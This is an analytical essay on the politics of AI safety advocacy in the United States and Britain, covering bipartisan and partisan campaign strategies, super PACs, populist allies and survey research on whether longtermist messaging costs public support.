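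Bipartisan work has been easier in the states. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a 2025 letter against a federal ban on state AI laws. Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota, led the signatories. Several advocacy groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, organised the letter. Guffey was a good choice because Trump had praised him a month earlier for his work on another technology law.

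The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts nine state bills that would require more transparency from AI developers. Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties. This even split is good evidence that neither party dominated the issue in the states. But eight of the nine bills had sponsors from only one party, and a Republican in one state and a Democrat in another can propose nearly the same law without cooperating.

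A second sponsor usually wants something in return. The concession may improve a bill, but it can also remove its most important part. Both happened in Jacobson and colleagues' Idaho case, where the sponsor won unanimous support after dropping the demand for proof that software was unbiased.

### Different reasons for different people

People can support the same measure for unrelated reasons, and the AI safety movement's most impressive victory so far depended on that. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the revolt that followed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene called it a violation of states' rights. Arkansas governor Sarah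 Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors defended their power to protect their citizens, and Steve Bannon didn't want "tech bros" to be free of rules for a decade. Union leaders and left-wing senators opposed it too. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That number exaggerates the opposition. By the time they voted, senators had realised the moratorium would fail, and nearly all of its supporters had abandoned it. Hardly any of the objections concerned extinction. The vote showed that people with different fears could block a law together, though writing one together is much harder.

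Their reasons also lead them to support different laws. Age limits for chatbots might satisfy a worried parent, and a union might accept a deal on layoffs, but neither measure would stop a company from training a system it couldn't control. An evangelical who believes that nothing should supersede human beings, whom God made in his image, may want to ban superhuman AI even if engineers prove it safe. Many AI safety researchers would be happy to build it in that case.

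Advocates get into more trouble when they adopt reasons they don't believe. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht criticised AI policy organisations in 2025 for rushing to match the new Trump administration. Groups that had spent years proposing regulation to Democrats began promising to "beat China", and some called a project "America First" only because it was in America. Leicht thinks Republican officials see through this easily. An organisation they had regarded as a fairly neutral source of expertise then looks like a clumsy political operator. Democrats notice too, so the organisation may end up without allies in either party.

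Groups that borrow political language can also end up helping policies they oppose. The administration scrapped Biden's limits on exporting computing power, which allowed large sales to the Middle East, and defended the decision by saying that America had to win the AI race. Most AI policy groups opposed such exports, but Leicht says they had spent months helping to popularise the race argument. He doesn't claim they caused the decision, and many other people were urging the administration to compete with China.

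Leicht still thinks groups should approach Republicans where they agree, for instance on competition with China or the effect of AI on American workers. Whittlestone recommends policies that also "genuinely" serve another goal. Using AI to develop vaccines faster would appeal to a government that wants economic growth, and it would reduce the danger from engineered pathogens. Better government monitoring of AI capabilities would help national security. Advocates could explain either policy to both parties at once without embarrassment, which is a reasonable test of whether their reasons are honest.

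### Open letters and broad coalitions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that they will be safe and controllable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories from Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Retired admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and Prince Harry also signed. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatories, including seven former members of Congress from both parties.

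The statement asks for far more than the 2023 sentence about extinction, which only called the risk a priority. Its two conditions also appeal to different people. A scientist may care mainly about the safety condition, while a populist may care more that companies get the public's permission.

That breadth let signatories disagree about what they had signed. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said experts wanted "to ban it". Their accounts left it unclear what the law should say. Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's poll, only 5% supported the current lack of regulation, but a smaller majority, 64%, wanted development to wait until scientists agreed it was safe.

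The institute went further in January 2026, when it gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel without telling them who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union officials and supporters of Bernie Sanders. The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry because corporate interests had come to dominate similar events. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March, with 34 principles under five headings. Even its least popular position had the approval of 94% of those present.

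Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said her union could press legislators about children's safety by itself, but legislators would be more nervous if churches, other unions and some of its usual opponents joined in. Secrecy probably helped such people speak freely, but it is an awkward way to begin a movement against unaccountable power, and the list of attendees is still private.

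Agreeing on principles has been easier than agreeing on a bill. In 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte presented a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and increased funding for the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, the industry would have got preemption, meaning federal law would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan.

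Leicht, in *The Flood*, blames this partly on the alliance that had defeated the moratorium. Child safety groups, unions and populists would never trade away state laws for narrow rules about catastrophic risk, so safety groups that depended on them couldn't easily make that trade either. The safety groups also believed that public concern was growing and would bring a better offer. Leicht calls that a reasonable bet and admits that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries that the next politician with an unusual compromise will expect an attack ad and keep quiet.

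Some of the new allies also have little power. Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI, claims to represent Trump's base. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration as saying that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence" in the White House. The source is anonymous and has an obvious motive to belittle the administration's critics, but the policies of September 2026 are consistent with the remark. Bannon's signature shows Republican voters that a Trump supporter can worry about AI, but it doesn't add any votes in the Senate.

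### A committee for each party

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, brought the nonpartisan strategy into elections. In late 2025 they founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future, a super PAC network that Andreessen's firm and other technology investors had funded. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Public First consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three political committees. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan.

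Separate committees let the network appeal to each party in its own terms. A Republican primary candidate gains little from praise from a group that also praises Democrats, but can welcome help from one called Defending Our Values. Carson leads the Democratic committee and Stewart the Republican one, so each party's politicians deal with a former colleague. The founders also chose reasons that appeal to both parties. At the launch, Carson spoke of risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity".

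The blogger danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, expected the network to concentrate on safeguards and stay out of unrelated fights, such as those over energy for data centres. That would follow the second-cause rule and save money. The network has also tried to reward politicians in the less friendly party. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports a project to support Hawley, senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds, all of whom had backed limits on AI.

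The network's design can't make its Democratic and Republican halves equal. By 1 December 2026, the Democratic committee had spent $18.49 million on campaigning (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and the Republican one had spent $7.88 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). Gage reports that the Democrats the network backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, in a year when Republicans did badly everywhere.

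Supporting friendly candidates in both parties also helps keep party leaders in power, even those who dismiss AI risk, and spending figures don't show this effect. A Republican who favours safety tests still votes for a Republican Speaker, who decides which bills reach the floor. When Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump's dismissal of AI risk, every Republican the network had helped elect was also helping to keep Johnson in charge. Advocates have to judge whether gaining an ally inside a party matters more than denying its leaders a seat.

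The network's funding exposes it to charges of secrecy. Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit like Public First Action doesn't have to. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objects that money passes from undisclosed donors to the nonprofit and then to the committees, so voters can't tell who paid for an advertisement. Citation Needed's *Public First* identifies Anthropic as the main funder and notes that critics suspect the company wants rules that would benefit it. The movement asks AI companies to be open about their risks, which makes it hard for the movement to defend hidden donations from one of them.

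Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit focused on fairness and accountability, thinks spending by both sides has already polarised the field. In a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, she said policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist. A network built to keep the issue bipartisan may therefore have helped to divide people over it, although Leading the Future announced its spending first.

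### Distance from effective altruism

Advocates can also try to separate AI safety from effective altruism. The Pentagon and many left-wing critics treat the two as the same thing. The Future of Life Institute describes its coalition as "pro-human", a phrase that a pastor or a union official can use without knowing about effective altruism.

Leicht wants donors to go beyond a new name and support many independent organisations, including some that appeal to Republicans or to politicians who like technology companies. He argues that a small cluster of funders in the effective altruist style who share contentious political views is easy to identify and raise money against. If concern about AI came from many groups, opponents would have no single one to attack. The organisations would sometimes contradict each other, which Leicht welcomes because no safety policy has yet been shown to work.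 Legislators looking for clear advice might find the disagreement less helpful.

In mid-2026, Leicht cited Emil Michael of the Pentagon as a security hawk whom nobody could mistake for an effective altruist. By September, Michael was leading the department's campaign against effective altruism. Officials outside the movement may take some dangers of AI seriously and still regard the movement's advocates as enemies.

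A new label doesn't change who funds AI safety work, either. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Opponents can quickly find these connections, and a group that has played them down will look as if it is hiding something.

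## The case for taking the political fight to opponents

Some advocates think years of careful persuasion have given politicians no reason to act. They want politicians to lose votes for siding with AI companies or ignoring the danger, even if the fight drives away potential allies.

### Making inaction cost votes

A member of Congress can agree with everything an AI safety expert tells her and still do nothing, because her voters won't punish her. Suppose she won her last election by five points. If 3% of voters switch from her to her opponent over AI, the margin moves by six points and she loses her seat, so she has a good reason to change her position first. A colleague who won by 30 points can ignore those voters unless someone challenges him in a primary.

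The AI industry adopted this method before its critics did. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traces it to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake punished candidates who opposed the rules it wanted and gave money to potential allies in both parties. Leading the Future then did the same for AI.

Work behind the scenes has produced fragile results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with Biden's executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Trump revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* is by a writer who had just complained that the movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight" when the proposed ban on state AI laws collapsed in July 2025.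 Populist anger contributed far more to defeating the ban than expert advice did.

Advocates of a fight also think the industry will resist any significant rule, however politely they propose it. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) argues that no leading lab will support a pause or a ban on superintelligence because either would cut AI companies' profits. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises the super PAC Guardrails Alliance.

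Anthropic is the obvious counterexample, since it gave $40 million to Public First Action, according to Gage, and its chief executive has called for slower development. themayadecline replies that Anthropic circulated a weak bill in 2026 and now has shareholders to satisfy. Congress has not yet voted on a rule costly enough to settle the argument.

Some advocates also doubt that they have time to build a consensus. But elections are slow too, and a plan to elect a friendlier president would do little if dangerous systems arrive in 2027. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from how quickly the British abolitionists changed public opinion. Even so, Parliament took 20 years from the founding of their committee in 1787 to ban the slave trade, and about three more decades to abolish slavery. If time is short, it makes more sense to frighten politicians already in office than to wait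 for better ones.

### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI and ControlAI put public pressure on legislators without siding with a political party. PauseAI, a network of groups that relies heavily on volunteers, wants governments to halt the development of AGI. It organises protests, encourages people to contact their representatives and forbids its members from breaking the law.

Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, says that anyone who accepts the group's proposals may join, whatever their reasons. He came from environmental policy and compares AI companies to Exxon, which misled the public about fossil fuels, so he objects when people in AI safety treat some labs as the "good guys". He shares the populists' distrust of industry but doesn't want to help one party, and he wants to avoid "at all costs" a partisan split like the one over climate change.

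The protests have been small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In March 2026 she spoke at a rally outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A crowd of that size would not make a politician worry about losing an election.

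ControlAI, a nonprofit founded in London whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. It briefs legislators individually, asks them to support its campaign publicly, and helps citizens write to their representatives. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

Voters can hold a politician to a public signature, which they cannot do with advice given in private. A backbencher also risks very little by signing while the government decides which bills Parliament debates. A call for binding rules commits signatories to much less than a call for a ban on superintelligence would.

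### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, by contrast, name politicians and try to defeat them. Gage calls this camp the AI populists and lists its funders as tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

| | Guardrails Alliance | Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Founders | Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, progressive organisers | Rob Flaherty, Biden's former digital strategist, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former Sanders aide |
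| Main demand | Stronger AI rules and less industry influence | No federal ban on state AI laws |
| Targets | Candidates with industry backing, from either party | Republican members of Congress |
| Advertising plans reported in October 2026 | $1.2 million | $6.5 million |

*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) names the group's first targets as two Republicans, Aaron Flint and Jay Feely, and a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez. Leading the Future had supported all three. A candidate is better off refusing its support if that support brings more hostile advertising than friendly advertising. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that other advocacy organisations had already asked a group of Democrats in April to refuse Leading the Future's support.

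Donors can feel this pressure too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after tech workers objected. His withdrawal is the best evidence that the tactic works, because it doesn't depend on interpreting an election. But Leading the Future says it has raised over $140 million, so it could afford the loss.

Tomorrow Together began with $4 million of ads against four House Republicans who had voted to block state AI laws, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). Some of the ads warned that chatbots could groom children, while others mentioned data centres, job losses and "the end of the world". The group then spent $2.5 million against two Republican senators, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026).

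Flaherty called the first campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy". All ten candidates the two groups opposed lost, but most were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, so there is no useful comparison to show whether the groups' opposition made a difference.

### A Democratic issue

For *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) interviewed five pollsters and strategists from the Democratic Party, who all wanted the party to be more aggressive towards the industry. One poll found that 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of Big Tech, social media and AI. Winsor warns that a Republican such as Hawley could claim the issue first.

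A party has good reasons to work on an issue it owns. Its primary candidates compete to promise more, its committee chairs hire specialists and its supporters expect results. The political scientist Patrick Egan found in *Partisan Priorities* (2013) that American parties put more legislation and spending into the issues they own, but pay less attention to general public opinion on them. If Democrats owned AI as an issue, they might therefore finally pass a law on it, but that law might suit their activists better than most voters.

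By October 2026 ambitious Democrats were moving in this direction. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report an analysis of 21 possible presidential candidates, whose mentions of technology on X had nearly quadrupled since January. Technology had also become the second most common topic in their press releases. But the most frequent subjects were data centres and phone bans in schools, and a party could campaign on both without having a policy on superintelligence.

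Democrats also disagree about what to propose. Some want to slow AI down, while others want the jobs that data centres bring and fear losing to China, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025). Representative Ted Lieu wants to negotiate a single federal standard, but Senator Chris Murphy would rather make opponents of people like Altman. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, recommends promising to make America "number one on AI" with safe products, a message that many AI companies could endorse.

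### Allies with other priorities

Many of the people angriest about AI aren't mainly worried about extinction. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun (2026) defines AI populism as seeing AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". On this view, it hardly matters whether a chatbot is useful. Gage similarly says that populists start from who has power, while other factions start from what AI is.

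Populist victories may therefore do little for safety. Mikie Sherrill ended her successful 2025 campaign for governor of New Jersey by promising to freeze electricity rates, and Abigail Spanberger won in Virginia after pledging to make data centres pay their own way. The Nation (2025) presents both results as proof that an anti-AI message works, but neither promise limits which AI models a company may train. A populist might also accept a powerful AI that the public owned, but a safety researcher would still want to know whether anyone could switch it off.

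The two camps overlap most on data centres. Over 800 community groups in 49 states are fighting them, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. These groups mostly object to higher bills, water use and distant shareholders, but a data centre can't be used to train a dangerous model while it is delayed. The essay concludes that allies can be useful even if they don't share one's beliefs.

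The delay may not last, because companies can build elsewhere. Sun thinks critics are probably right that local bans push construction abroad, but adds that people who feel powerless use whatever leverage they have. A ban on new data centres also doesn't require anyone to test a model. Gage notes that even some populists doubt that AI regulation should be tied to the fight over data centres.

Supporters of an alliance think the fears are connected. Alex McCoy, who recruits left-wing allies for Humans First, calls job losses and surveillance "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires seeking too much power, and thinks extinction risk has the same cause. This explanation fits a company that ignores warnings to beat its rivals, but it fits less well if the problem is technical, since a careful and accountable laboratory could also lose control of a system it didn't understand.

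In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Jeff Hauser (2026) argues that if advocates really expect a catastrophe, they should sacrifice some of their other preferences to prevent it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who refuses to work with populists out of distaste. It's less persuasive when the proposed law wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely.

The camps may be moving closer together. The Democratic analyst David Shor has found a sharp rise in fears of catastrophic harm from AI, and says that politicians who can speak in a "sci-fi register" will benefit enormously. If he is right, populist candidates will have their own reasons to talk about loss of control, but they would still need a bill that addresses it.

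### Losing Republican allies

A campaign against Republicans may lose the movement the votes it needs in the Senate. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Republicans were openly split over the ban on state AI laws when it returned. Ron DeSantis has also defended state regulation against Trump's wishes, so the movement still has Republican allies it could lose.

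Attacking politicians changes their behaviour only if those who behave better can avoid the attacks. Tomorrow Together attacked House Republicans for backing the ban on state laws, but the ban was part of Trump's tax bill, which nearly all of them voted for. Those who voted for it included Marjorie Taylor Greene, who later became one of the ban's best-known critics. The vote is therefore a poor way to tell committed opponents from people who might change their minds.

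Guardrails Alliance had a fairer rule, since it opposed a Democrat who had industry support, but its rhetoric is less welcoming. Few Republicans could support Thomas's promise, quoted in Blavity, to stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector".

Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, argued that taking on Big Tech could win over Trump voters, according to NOTUS. That may be true, but it is a way to replace Republican politicians rather than to win their legislative votes. Supporters of a political fight can reply that Republican leaders already dismiss AI risk, and that only the fear of losing more seats will change their minds.

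A fight can also make compromise harder. In *The devil you know*, Leicht complained that some safety advocates and some on the tech right thought they didn't need a deal on preemption. A credible electoral threat should improve the terms of a deal, but supporters who have heard for two years that the industry is corrupt may see any agreement with it as a betrayal.

### Losing control of the message

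In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that AI safety is badly suited to mass politics because its demands have to keep changing. If a movement had formed around stopping at GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, its demand would soon have become unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and point to the number of deaths each time, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs, inequality or general hostility to technology.

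He also fears that organising will discredit public concern that already exists. Senators took opposition to the moratorium seriously because it looked spontaneous. If rich donors had paid to create it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. He prefers groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which represents young people.

A reader of Leicht's essay replied that changing demands can help a populist movement, since much of the coalition behind Brexit later regrouped around the same leader. The coalition's two simple themes, migration and control, stayed the same. "Who controls AI?" could serve the same purpose, but it is the populists' theme rather than the safety movement's.

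McCoy makes the more practical reply that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and organised groups will shape the result, so safety advocates who stay away will find their concerns left out. The growth of opposition to data centres in 2026 supports him, because a populist movement now exists and safety advocates can only choose whether to join it. But joining doesn't guarantee influence, and a few hundred protesters have little bargaining power.

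### Threats and violence

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation. Police also arrested two other people over shots fired at the house within days of the attack, but reportedly found no link between them and the 20-year-old.

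People with different complaints have also made threats. That same month, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

Opponents can use such attacks against the whole cause, including groups that had no part in them. Careless language makes this easier. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the labs shut down.

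Organisers reply that politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, though nobody has shown that joining a campaign makes a potential attacker less dangerous. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have warned of disaster for decades without provoking a wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because few climate campaigners say that a handful of named executives may kill everyone within ten years.

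Disruptive protest that harms no one can sometimes help moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group, says that Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking roads but made home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Leicht thinks this works only when the public can tell the moderates from the radicals. Telling them apart would be difficult in AI safety, where the same donors might fund both.

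## Whether talk of the distant future costs support

If people turn against AI safety because they dislike appeals to the distant future, advocates can talk about people alive now instead, which is easier than changing their donors or demands. New wording won't prevent hostility that has other causes. In early 2022, before most of the public attacks, effective altruists debated whether talk of the distant future loses support, and psychologists have since tested parts of the argument.

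### The 2022 debate

In February 2022 Neel Nanda proposed in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* that introductions to effective altruism leave out moral philosophy. Nanda had just started work at Anthropic and did not really consider himself a longtermist. He thought two factual claims were enough: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that a biological catastrophe has at least a 0.1% chance. He argued that anyone who accepts either claim has a reason to work on the problem under most moral views, and that each further premise, such as the equal value of people not yet born, gives listeners another point to reject.

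Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander made the same case more bluntly in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. If you are under about 50, he wrote, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". Advocates who begin with descendants in the year 30,000 invite an argument about ethics when they need one about whether the danger is real. They also invite the complaint that they neglect people suffering now. Outside the movement, Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* agreed that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

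Nanda's minimum figures imply that a person has a 1.1% chance of dying in one of the two catastrophes, because the chance of avoiding both is 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.9%. The table spreads that risk evenly over 60 years and shows the resulting risk for people of different ages. The second row replaces the 1% for AI with 10%, the low end of Nanda's best guess.

| Assumed risk over 60 years | Person with 60 years left | 40 years left | 20 years left |
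|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1%, biological 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| AI 10%, biological 0.1% | 10.1% | 6.8% | 3.5% |

At the rate Shulman and Thornley use, an American has about a 0.6% chance of dying in a car accident over 60 years. Even Nanda's minimum is nearly twice that, and the comparison doesn't count future generations.

The sum shows that the danger is worth worrying about, but not that any particular project is worth its cost. Alexander calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 living people's lives, which good charities could save for $30 million. He expects $30 million to reduce the risk by much more than one in a million, so he doubts that counting future people makes much difference in practice. Nobody has measured how much the money would reduce the risk. If he is wrong, someone who counts only the living should buy bednets,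 while a longtermist who expects 100 trillion future lives would value a one-in-a-million reduction at 100 million lives and keep paying.

Nanda's approach also depends entirely on the probabilities. He admits that they are "really weird beliefs" and that the moral arguments he wants to leave out may matter much more to someone who rejects those beliefs.

MacAskill, who was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, disagreed in a reply to Alexander. He argued that a movement should promote its goals rather than the means it currently favours, because the means may change. For example, people who learn to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals. Someone recruited by fear of AI might decide that the chance of a safe AI making them immortal is worth the risk, and want AI built faster. If AI progress slowed, such recruits would drift away and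 the people who had frightened them would look foolish. He wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on. He promoted the weaker version of longtermism partly because he was more confident of it.

Some of the movement's professional recruiters sided with Nanda. Claire Zabel, in *EA and longtermism not a crux for saving the world* (2023), recommended that outreach put more emphasis on existential risk and transformative technology and less on effective altruism and longtermism. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, also granted $88,240 for experiments on how the public responds to different branding, according to its *Rethink Priorities effective altruism brand strategy research*.

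### How bad people think extinction would be

Longtermists think the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of nearly everyone, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public agrees, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It has three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Those who did were then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Participants who chose the second difference were counted as seeing extinction as uniquely bad.

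The table shows the percentage who chose it, in samples of 1,251 British and 855 American adults. Each participant saw one version of the question.

| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44 | 35 |
| People become unable to have children | 47 | 29* |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long, utopian future | 77 | 67 |

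*\* Not significantly different from the version with no prompt.*

Without prompting, most people think first of the victims, as Nanda and Alexander assumed. A short reminder about the long term roughly doubles the share who give the longtermist answer, so many people seem to have overlooked the argument rather than rejected it. The utopian version is less useful to campaigners, who can't promise voters a future without war or sadness.

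In an American sample of 183, Schubert and colleagues also found that 78% thought extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat lower figures in the United States and China, 66 to 70%, but its respondents could answer "neither good nor bad". Under 10% in any sample thought extinction would be good. When Americans rated reasons why it would be bad, failing in a duty to protect future generations was among the strongest, along with the loss of human progress and the pain of those who died. The subject of future people evidently does not put people off.

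### Near-term risk doesn't settle priorities either

Coleman and colleagues' findings count more heavily against Nanda's proposal. The median American in their first study put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, and about three-quarters put it at 1% or more. These estimates cover extinction from any cause, but most of these people already accept something like Nanda's premise without drawing his conclusion. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

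In the same study, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 other Americans ranked it against seven everyday issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. A poll about extinction alone will therefore exaggerate how much people would give up to prevent it.

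Two attempts to change these priorities failed. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't significantly raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction over healthcare, schools and other issues. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. Their priorities didn't change, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

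These samples were small or came from online panels, but the results suggest that the main obstacle would remain even if advocates left out the philosophy. People who already think they face a substantial risk of dying in a catastrophe still want the government to fix hospitals first.

### Testing the labels

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited early message tests by Rethink Priorities in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with educated members of the public. One of the most popular messages was about the odds that "your children or grandchildren" would face a threat, and another was a call for a good future for "the children of their children". Both are about the future, but people can easily imagine their own grandchildren.

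Later tests found that the word "longtermism" was clearly unpopular. In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies, including one in which about 2,100 American adults rated various causes. Some saw only a name, some only a description and some both. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups, and people chose it most often as the item they liked least. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well in all three groups.

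In a British study of about 1,200 adults, AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction were the most popular items, ahead of effective altruism and action on climate change. Longtermism was the least popular by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of people would prefer effective giving, the next lowest, to longtermism. People also wanted to learn more about AI safety and catastrophic risk than about longtermism, which interested them least.

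It's less clear that talk of the distant future caused the dislike. The description of catastrophic risk reduction mentioned pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. The description of longtermism mentioned no danger, and presented influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" as a key moral priority. The descriptions therefore differed in how concrete they were as well as in how far ahead they looked. A fairer test would describe the same pandemic programme in two ways, as protection for people alive today and as protection for people in the year 3000.

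A low rating also isn't the same as opposition. When Americans saw only a name, ratings were lower mainly because more people answered neutrally, probably without knowing what the name meant. Nobody was asked whether they would vote against a longtermist candidate or sign a petition against a longtermist charity. Rethink Priorities warns against reading too much into its pilots, which could detect only large differences. Intuition isn't a better guide, though. Forecasters on the prediction site Manifold got four of six results wrong, and expected the British public to prefer effective altruism to catastrophic risk reduction.

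### What happens when people hear the argument

If longtermist philosophy provoked hostility, people who read or heard it should become less supportive. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, showed online participants either four pages of MacAskill's book or the first ten minutes of one of his lectures, while a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then rated statements about duties to people living 1,000 to a million years from now. In a separate study on climate change, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, gave one group a 385-word excerpt from the same book.

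The table shows effect sizes. Each is the difference from the control group divided by the spread of individual scores. An effect size of 0.43 means that a random person who saw the lecture would score higher than a random person in the control group about 62% of the time. For an effect size of 0.14, the figure is about 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

| Participants in the study | Material | Concern for future people | Policy support | Donations |
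|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,033 | Book pages | 0.21 | 0.06* | not tested |
| 1,033 | Lecture | 0.43 | 0.30 | not tested |
| 969 | Book pages and a written reflection | 0.09* | not tested | 0.21 |
| 969 | Lecture | 0.21 | not tested | 0.19 |
| 3,175 | Short excerpt | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05* |

*\* Not statistically significant. The policies were legal protection for future people in the first study and environmental measures in the last.*

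Every effect is positive, though several are too small to distinguish from zero. The lecture raised support for legal protection of people living 1,000 or more years from now, but its effect on support for protecting people 100 years from now was not significant. If talk of distant people put audiences off, we would expect the opposite.

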